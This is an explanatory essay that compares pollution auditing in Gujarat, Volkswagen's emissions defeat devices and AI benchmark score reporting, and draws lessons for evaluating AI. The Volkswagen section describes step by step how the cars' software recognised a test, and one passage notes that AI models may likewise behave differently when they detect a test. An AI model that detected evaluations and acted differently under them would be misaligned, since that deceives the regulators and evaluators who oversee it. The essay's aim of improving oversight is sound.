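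The third row assumes that auditors never failed a reading that the colleges would have passed. If they sometimes did, a reported pass was even weaker evidence of compliance. Under the old system, an auditor's pass raised the chance that a reading was within the limit from about 56% to 66% at best, so this check by an outside professional deserved very little credit. Under the new system, a pass could raise the chance from about 61% to 92%. False passes fell from about 29 per hundred readings to about 5, a drop of roughly 80%.

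Some false reporting continued under the new system. Its auditors placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14%. The system also didn't persuade more plants to submit audits. In both groups, between a quarter and just over a third of plants submitted none in a given year, despite the threat of closure.

### Cleaner water, but not many more compliant plants

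About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports the fall as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

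The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. When the board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

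The size of the effect also depends on a few plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They estimated the new system's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive.

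### Which change mattered

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and the economists doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who got higher pay but faced no re-checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Re-checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

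The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. At the start of the second year, when pay first depended on accuracy, auditors in the new system suddenly reported higher pollution, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after one of their plants received a surprise re-check, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

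In the experiment, some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The difference therefore can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors, and the old system's results can't be blamed only on a few dishonest firms. Vetting auditors more carefully under the old system would probably have done less than a regulator hoped.

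### Who pays for factory inspections

Like pollution auditors' findings, those of factory auditors vary with who pays. Big brands hire auditors to check working conditions and other standards at their suppliers' factories, and sometimes the supplier pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

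This study covers far more audits than the Gujarat experiment, but it is weaker evidence of cause. Suppliers were not randomly assigned to pay for their audits, so those that paid may have differed in other ways. No second team measured what the auditors missed, either. Still, the study's finding on repeat visits raises a separate concern, that an auditor can grow too familiar with a factory even if someone else pays.

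### The limits of more inspection

The board could have sent its own inspectors more often instead of repairing the audits. The same economists also tested this in Gujarat, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 draft, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as others to get an inspection and a citation. But the board found no more of the polluters it cared most about, the extreme ones with emissions five times the limit.

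The extra visits mostly went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the board had poor information about which plants were polluting, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

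Randomness therefore helped when it was used to assign auditors, because plants could no longer seek out a lenient one. It did little when used to choose which plants to inspect, since the regulator lost the benefit of what it already knew. A regulator short of staff would do better to assign auditors at random and use its own judgement about which firms most need checking.

### What survived of the reform

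The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but the changes needed the High Court's permission and didn't begin until 2015. The board then introduced software that matched auditors with plants at random, so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice. *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020), a notice from the compliance firm Simpliance, indicates that the board was still using random allotment for the 2020–21 audits.

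The re-checks fared worse. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still reading the reports themselves and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggested a lack of money and staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The original experiment tested the parts only together, so its 80% fall in false passes may not apply to this reduced version.

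India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between data in the audit reports and data from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the reports gave a calculated total for the pollution released, and five of those totals were wrong. The board hadn't raised the missing figures with the auditors, and it kept the reports from the public. CAG concluded that the scheme's "very purpose" was defeated.

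The evidence on honesty alone doesn't support so harsh a verdict. CAG examined big facilities such as power stations and refineries, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles. CAG also didn't repeat the auditors' measurements, so the mismatches could be due to bias, poor work or changing emissions. Random assignment may have continued while other parts of the scheme got worse.

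For years no other state copied Gujarat. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered doing so but, as of 2019, still let plants certify their own compliance. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and two clauses still refer to audits that the company itself assigns. The rules also don't require anyone to re-measure a random sample of auditors' readings. The government has since chosen the National Productivity Council, a body under the commerce ministry, to register auditors and monitor their performance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reports that environmentalists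 worry private auditors could leave industry unchecked.

### What AI regulators could copy

The same audit firms reported differently under different rules, and this is the result that carries over best to AI. An AI evaluator's skill and sincerity are not much of a safeguard if its next contract depends on the developer it is testing. Pooled payment would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and someone else could choose the evaluator and set a fee high enough to cover serious testing.

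AI evaluations are harder to re-check than pollution readings. The colleges could repeat a pollution reading cheaply within days, using a standard method, and compare it with a legal limit. Two honest teams testing an AI model can get different scores because their test setups differ, so a mismatch wouldn't show which team was wrong. Paying evaluators to match the re-check could even make things worse, because they would have a reason to copy the setup they expected the second team to use, along with its blind spots. A regulator could more easily re-check narrower claims, such as whether the same test with the same setup gives the reported score, although a rerun would share any weakness of the original test.

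Random assignment also works less well in a small market. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of people qualified to evaluate them. Suppose there were four evaluators and a lottery assigned one to each developer every year. An evaluator would have a 25% chance of getting the same developer again the next year and about a 68% chance of getting it at least once in the next four years, so it would still have reason to stay on good terms with that developer. A lottery might also assign a team that specialises in cyberattacks to judge a model's knowledge of biology.

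Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as financial auditors do. This would suit AI, where an evaluator may need weeks to understand a company's systems, but it would also give the evaluator and the company time to become friendly. Duflo and colleagues also note that auditors in a market with only a few firms may protect their reputations more carefully, since each has more to lose, but that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight.

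A small market also makes bias harder to detect. Hundreds of readings just below a limit revealed the problem in Gujarat, but five AI developers that narrowly passed a safety test might all be telling the truth. And if the same few evaluators audited developers and re-checked each other's audits, each would have a reason to go easy on the rest. The colleges had no such reason, because they never audited these plants. An AI regulator could copy this by using a government institute for re-checks and barring developers from hiring it for the original audit.

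## Car emissions tests and the Volkswagen case

American car makers test their own cars for pollution, and a government laboratory repeats some of the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests for years, although on the road they gave off up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and asthma attacks. The laboratory readings were accurate, but the cars' software detected when a test was under way and ran the pollution controls fully only then.

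### Who tests a new car

To sell a new model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) explains the process. The manufacturer tests the car and sends the EPA the results and a list of any design features that change how the pollution controls work under particular conditions. These features are legal for certain purposes, such as protecting the engine from damage, but one that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason is an illegal "defeat device".

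The EPA then repeats some of the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It repeats about 15% of them, choosing some cars at random and others because they seem risky, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Manufacturers must also test some privately owned cars after about 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and the EPA tests some used cars itself.

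All these tests took place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the car's wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main city pattern, or cycle, lasts about 31 minutes, and anyone can look it up in the regulations.

In the EU, a national authority approves each new car model, and the approval is valid in every member state. The authorities delegated testing to "technical services", which manufacturers could choose and had to pay. A European Parliament inquiry found that these fees were a significant source of revenue for the authorities and the technical services, which did only the minimum checks the law required. Most testing took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories, where they could rehearse many times before the official test.

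European car makers could therefore shop around much as Gujarat's factories did. In the United States, a manufacturer could not choose a more lenient laboratory than the EPA's, but Volkswagen's software defeated the tests in both Europe and the United States.

### How the software recognised a test

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed the method from the program in the cars' engine computers and from technical documents that circulate among car enthusiasts. Bosch, a parts supplier, built the computer and appears to have written the code, and Volkswagen set the values that the code used. A function with the misleading name "acoustic condition" decided whether the car was in test mode:

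1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. Almost any ordinary start met its conditions, so the car began in test mode.
2. Once the car was moving, the software kept track of the time and the distance travelled.
3. It compared them with up to seven stored profiles. Each profile gave a minimum and maximum distance for every moment of a trip, and several closely matched official test cycles.
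4. If the car strayed outside a profile, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip.
5. When it had ruled out all of them, it switched the car to road mode.

The software did not need to be certain that a car was being tested. Staying in test mode until the trip matched no known test made sense, because a few unnecessary minutes in that mode on the road did Volkswagen little harm, while switching to road mode in the laboratory could have exposed the scheme.

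Volkswagen had a practical reason not to run the emissions controls fully all the time. Feeding some exhaust back into a diesel engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that, in normal use, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles instead of the required 120,000. According to prosecutors' account, reported by DieselNet, when parts began to fail in some cars around 2012, Volkswagen engineers suspected that the cars had been running in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system.

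Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. They also found a much simpler device in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often after the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European laboratory test lasted just under 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test.

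Regulators had seen similar tricks before. In the early 1990s, General Motors set some Cadillacs to run a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and official tests at the time were done with it off. In 1974, the EPA brought a case against Volkswagen itself for failing to disclose two devices that altered the pollution controls on about 25,000 cars.

### Three cars on California roads

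The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research group, commissioned the small West Virginia University study that exposed Volkswagen. European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the ICCT wanted measurements from American roads. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

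Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three diesel cars for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They rented two and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare the cars. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. California's certification laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers. The report called the cars A, B and C, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified A and B as Volkswagens.

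| Nitrogen oxides compared with the legal limit | Car A (Volkswagen) | Car B (Volkswagen) | Car C (another model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official city cycle in the laboratory | about half | just over a third | not tested |
| Five road routes | 15 to 35 times | 5 to 20 times | at or below, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Unusual driving couldn't explain the difference. The Los Angeles city route largely followed the streets that engineers had used to design the official city cycle. The road tests also began with warm engines, which normally produce less nitrogen oxide than cold ones. And car C met the limit on four of the five routes, so a diesel car could meet it in ordinary traffic.

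The team also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but were within the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed. A short road test under those conditions could have missed the problem.

Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to these three cars. Their measurements showed that two of them polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but could not establish that Volkswagen had intended this.

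### From an odd result to an admission

The EPA and the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, then investigated. In September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, according to the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA's formal accusation on September 18 covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that the software was in 11 million cars worldwide.

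Within weeks, regulators' further tests had found evidence of defeat devices in larger 3-litre diesels as well. In January 2016 California rejected Volkswagen's recall plan for the smaller engines, and in June the company agreed to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three crimes, and pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The charges included obstructing justice, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

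### Why the government laboratories missed it

The EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a tiny share of American cars and didn't seem to need special attention, Volkswagen had hidden the software, and the EPA's repeat tests used only the standard cycles.

Relying on standard test cycles did the most damage. The EPA could have repeated every test instead of 15% of them and still found nothing, because the cars did pass. A car with the software was about as likely to pass as a clean one, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and a pass deserved almost no credit, whether it came from the government's laboratory or Volkswagen's.

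In Gujarat, repeating the measurements worked because auditors had written down false numbers. The EPA's checks can catch false numbers too. After new rules in 2012, it audited manufacturers' figures for road resistance, which determine how hard a car must work on the rollers. Understating road resistance makes a car look cleaner and more economical than it is. The audits uncovered violations that led to a $100 million penalty.

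Adding more standard tests would not have solved the problem if those tests were also public. The United States already used five test cycles, including one for fast, aggressive driving and one for cold weather. The early versions of Volkswagen's engine software that Contag and colleagues examined stored no test profiles, but a later one stored seven.

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) argues that a single, precisely defined test made the cheating a trivial programming task. A tester can disrupt such software in the laboratory by changing the test slightly. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a diesel car on two altered versions of the European cycle, both of which stayed within 15 km/h of the original throughout. One version raised nitrogen oxide emissions by about 24 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km), but the other raised them by 404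 mg/km, more than tripling them. A tester may therefore need to try several variations, and should not reveal in advance which ones.

Regulators had good reasons for publishing the cycle, though. A fixed public test is the same for every manufacturer, and other laboratories can repeat it. Road results are harder to compare. On the West Virginia team's motorway route, the average speed was 78 km/h around midday and 42 km/h in the evening rush hour. A company that fails a road test can blame the traffic or the weather, which may sometimes be the real cause.

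Testers who suspect cheating can still leave gaps in their tests. After the scandal, European governments tested diesel cars on the road, but almost entirely in winter, according to ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU*. Many manufacturers reduced pollution controls in cold weather, which they said protected the engine, so the winter tests could not distinguish this practice from other defeat devices that might also have been active. ICCT (2019) later tested two cars while varying conditions such as temperature and test length. Emissions rose sharply after small changes in temperature, and the effects of several suspected devices seemed to add up.

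### Less predictable tests and stronger powers

The EPA told manufacturers in September 2015 that it might test any car under any conditions a driver could reasonably encounter. Its "special testing" uses altered versions of the standard cycles, new cycles and portable instruments on the road. By January 2017 this testing had led the agency to accuse Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in Jeep and Ram diesels. The inspector general recommended writing special testing into the agency's procedures, because the agency might otherwise drop it when money was short. Staff numbers had stayed flat while the number of applications and cars had grown.

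The EU changed more, since its old system had been weaker. In 2017 it began to replace the old laboratory cycle with a longer and more varied one, and it also introduced a test on public roads with portable instruments. The European Court of Auditors describes several other changes:

- Since 2016, manufacturers have had to declare the strategies that their pollution controls follow, including any that apply only under particular conditions.
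- The authority that approved a model must later test some cars of that model that are already in use. Separate national authorities must also check cars on the market, and the Commission's methods for finding defeat devices include surprise tests.
- The European Commission can test cars itself, suspend or withdraw approvals, order recalls and review how national authorities supervise the technical services. It can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car if no member state has already done so.
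- Recognised outside groups can run official tests, and manufacturers must disclose the data needed for this.

Some of these checks cover few cars. From 2020, national market authorities had to test one vehicle for every 40,000 registered, and only a fifth of those tests had to cover exhaust emissions. For the Netherlands, this meant emissions tests on three cars a year. The Commission's own laboratory planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, at least as many as the EPA's average of 40 between 2009 and 2013. Outside groups have the right to test cars, but the portable equipment alone costs about €80,000.

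The road test also has published boundaries, which exclude aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C. It is less predictable than the laboratory test, but a manufacturer still knows roughly what it will involve and could design a car to be clean within those boundaries and dirty outside them. For this reason, the Court of Auditors suggested testing cars in use beyond the official boundaries.

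### Has the gap closed?

For nitrogen oxides, the gap eventually narrowed a great deal in new diesel cars. Under the standard in force from 2011, European diesels averaged about 800 mg/km on the road against a limit of 180. Early cars under the next standard averaged about 450 against a limit of 80, so average emissions rose from about four times the limit to nearly six times. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had passed the new road test, which allowed up to 168 mg/km. The allowance was due to fall to about 114 by 2021, still above the laboratory limit because portable instruments are less accurate.

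These results show that manufacturers could build much cleaner diesels once they had to pass a test on the road. But the results come from the official test itself, in its first years, before the compulsory checks on used cars had produced much evidence.

Older cars improved less. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million vehicles in the EU, mostly to update their software. When Austrian, German and Swiss motoring clubs tested nine recalled cars, nitrogen oxide emissions had fallen by an average of only 25%, and the cars still emitted about 590 mg/km in a test that simulated motorway driving.

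In 2001 the average new car in Europe emitted about 7% more carbon dioxide on the road than in its official test, and by 2016 it emitted about 40% more. Manufacturers could widen this gap without a defeat device, and some did so by exploiting leeway in the old test rules, for example on tyre pressure and on disconnecting the alternator, which charges the battery. In a 2018 study, the European Commission's researchers expected the new laboratory cycle to reduce the gap significantly.

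The new cycle also gave manufacturers a reason to overstate their cars' emissions. The Commission had proposed future carbon dioxide targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point, so a higher starting point would make the later targets easier to meet. It examined 114 newly approved vehicles and found that declared emissions were on average 4.5% higher than measured emissions, and 15% higher in one case. The Commission therefore planned to base the starting point on measured values. A regulator that assumed manufacturers understate emissions, and routinely adjusted declared figures upward, would have made these figures less accurate.

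### For and against a central tester

The Volkswagen case is strong evidence against relying on one official test, even if an honest and competent public body runs it. California's laboratory had no commercial reason to favour Volkswagen, yet it passed the same two cars that failed on the road. It could not detect the problem because it used the test method that Volkswagen's software was designed to beat. The same risk arises with AI models that behave differently when they detect a test.

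The case for a central authority rests on what happened after the West Virginia study. Unlike the researchers, regulators could demand an explanation from Volkswagen, withhold a certificate or order a recall. If regulators had lacked those powers, the company might have kept blaming technical faults or unusual driving conditions.

Europe's experience supports this view. In 2011, four years before Volkswagen's admission, the European Commission's own researchers reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions. The finding prompted work on a new test but did not force any manufacturer to explain the gap. As of early 2019, no EU country had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules, although some had fined Volkswagen under consumer law and the company had paid €1 billion in a separate German case.

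Outside testing also depended on luck. In slides about its own work, West Virginia University (2019) says that serendipity played a major role. Volkswagen had been selling the cars since 2008, and if the team had happened to choose three models like car C, it might have found little worth reporting. The team also needed the official test, because the most damaging evidence was the contrast between the road results and the passes in California's laboratory.

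But the authority can demand explanations and order recalls no matter who finds a problem or how. An authority that has approved a car may be reluctant to find that it made a mistake. German environmental groups proposed letting manufacturers certify their own cars while an independent authority with no part in approving them tested cars on the road.

A drawback of keeping some tests secret is that manufacturers must trust the regulator to treat them all equally. The EPA's inspector general suggested explaining the general scope of special testing while keeping the methods secret. Regulators can also look for suspicious cars more cheaply. Roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study, but the EPA used such data only occasionally, and nobody noticed the pattern until someone went back through the data.

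## Benchmark scores reported by developers and re-run by outsiders

When AI developers release a model, they publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Many benchmarks are public, as the official emissions cycles were, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the test and compare the results. This makes benchmark scores some of the easiest claims to check among those developers make about their own models.

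### Eight models on one science test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and checked whether the published score differed from Epoch's by more than chance would explain.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
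|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch AI compared eight published scores with its own results, found no statistically significant differences, and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral's score was not really a self-report, because it came from another evaluator and the company endorsed it. Six of the other seven were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference was only 1.1 points. Epoch AI's own scores had a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the test would flag a single model's score only if it was off by about four to six points, and would have missed a habit of rounding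 up slightly.

Epoch AI chooses which models to test, and philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking, so it is much more independent than a hired auditor. But its agreement with developers' scores may be partly a result of how outside evaluators work. In a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI describes evaluators experimenting at length to replicate known scores when they access a model through another company's service. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but an evaluator who stops looking for mistakes once the scores match is relying partly on the score they are supposed to check.

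Epoch AI also found a large gap on the same test. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI averaged 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not tell which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. This model was not among the eight in the main comparison, which included only one per developer.

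### How the setup changes a score

Evaluators have to make some decisions even when they run a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond each worded the instructions differently. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though the test is so short that chance could explain the difference. Marking rules can matter more for weak models. Three older models scored about 15% or less, below the 25% expected from guessing, because Epoch AI gave no marks for answers written in the wrong format.

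The setup matters much more when a model has to carry out a task in many steps. It then needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes back the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing only the scaffold altered GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The interface used to reach the model can matter too. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a test with simulated customers between runs through its own interface and runs through the industry's standard one.

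Outsiders are more likely than developers to run into these problems because they often run open models through hosting companies. Epoch AI found that some of these companies cut answers short or returned errors, which lowered the scores in its experiment. When an outsider reports a lower score than the developer did, the mistake may therefore be in the outsider's test.

Developers seldom remove such differences when they compare their models with rivals'. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 randomly sampled technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer had rerun the rival models under the same setup in only eight of them. A reader of the other 32 can't assume that a two-point lead came from a better model.

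### Larger collections of scores

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project for the research fellowship SPAR, found a bigger gap than Epoch AI did. Donahue compared 194 pairs of scores, each from a developer and an outsider testing the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 6.6, according to SPAR. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

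This comparison covers 15 benchmarks instead of one, but the matching was much rougher. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks and, where records were incomplete, judged whether the setups were comparable. The project's own audit listed 27 problems with the method, including arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. The same page describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 5.0. That figure is best treated as a rough estimate. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that developers lied, because a developer can use the setup that suits its model, while an outsider usually runs every model the same way.

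*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles a far larger collection, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Most of the results it describes in detail came from outsiders. For GPT-5, 27 results came from OpenAI and 186 from others. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, 383 of 401 models had only outside scores, six had only developers' scores and 12 had both. But the collection draws heavily on public leaderboards, so outsiders probably do a smaller share of all testing than they do in this collection.

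Outsiders report many scores, but 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a benchmark in the collection had results from only one party. Where several parties had reported, Reuel and colleagues counted a disagreement if scores differed by more than 5%. By one count, scores disagreed in 7.2% of the combinations. A second count included only the 181 cases where different organisations had scores on the same measure, and scores disagreed in 94 of these (52%). The second count is more useful for judging how often a re-run changes the result, but its sample is small and unrepresentative.

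Neither count measures exaggeration by developers, because two outsiders can also disagree. Hugging Face reported an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, reported 61.8%. A gap that large suggests that one setup was broken or that the collection had listed two sizes of Llama 3.2 under one name.

Readers usually can't investigate such gaps. Of the 5,079 MMLU-Pro results, 98% lacked the temperature, the maximum length of an answer, or both, and without these nobody can repeat the test exactly. Most of those results came from outsiders, so poor documentation isn't only a developers' problem. But developers did worse on the 180 combinations that both sides had reported. Their entries included none of these basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them.

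### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI created. The next-best model solved about 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results raised questions about OpenAI's transparency.

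The two tests differed in at least three ways. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in the announcement that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used a lot of computing power on each problem. A developer can use this computing power to let the model reason for longer, or to have it try each problem many times and submit its most common answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts and otherwise gives a different wrong answer each time. A single attempt will probably fail, but the most common answer across 100 attempts will almost certainly be right.

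OpenAI also tested an earlier version of o3 than the one it sold, and Epoch AI used a later, larger set of problems. A model's score can change if the added problems are harder or easier. Because all three things differed between the tests, it is impossible to tell from the two scores how much of the 15-point gap each one caused.

OpenAI may therefore have reported its own result accurately, and Chen disclosed the most important condition. But customers who bought o3 in April did not get a model that solved a quarter of the problems under ordinary settings. Anyone comparing 25% with the rivals' 2% would also have needed to know whether the rival models had used as much computing power.

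### Which version to submit

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Meta denied reports in 2025 that it had raised Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version instead of the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, criticises a related practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. A developer can test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Suppose it tests 20 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. Even if the developer fabricates nothing, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 4.7 points above the model's true ability.

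If a developer tested several versions and reported the best score, an outsider could remove most of the luck from that score by rerunning the winning version. A rerun would help less if the developer had tuned one version to do well on the test, because that version would score well again. The outsider would then have to test the version that customers get.

In Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond, Meta's score for a released Llama 4 model was 2.8 points too high. This was the largest overstatement of the eight, but it could have been due to chance. A developer can therefore pass a comparison on one benchmark and still have misled people about others.

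### Scores that changed on launch day

OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after publishing them. Forlini compared archived copies of the page. The hallucination rate listed for Astra (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, the score listed for Anthropic's rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

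OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some changes also favoured Anthropic, whose models gained about two points each on a healthcare test. An engineer at Snorkel AI, a company that works on benchmarks, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model and the test setup are often still changing days before a launch. He wanted developers to explain what had changed whenever they revised a score.

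The hallucination figure was the hardest to check because it came from OpenAI's internal benchmark. Two Stanford researchers said that OpenAI's technical documentation contained barely any details of this test, not even the number of questions. When the figure changed, outsiders could not rerun the test to find out which score was more accurate, as they could have with a public benchmark.

According to a note on the page, each score was "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the settings that control how long OpenAI's models reason. This may explain why Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out unfamiliar games without instructions, rose from 98.6% in OpenAI's draft to 99.99% on the published page. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, ran its own tests and reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 98.6% at its top effort setting and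 99.9% at a lower one.

### Two verified scores for one model

Those ARC-AGI-3 scores came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize also runs a standard setup, the same for every developer, where a model can carry information from one move to the next only in notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

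Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both scores for two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon:

| Model | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The setup can also change which model ranks first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results*, the main list of scores, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

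ARC Prize verified both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores, so dishonesty can't explain the 30-point gap. ARC Prize regards the two setups as measuring different things. The standard setup compares models under equal conditions. The adapted setup measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what that developer's customers would get.

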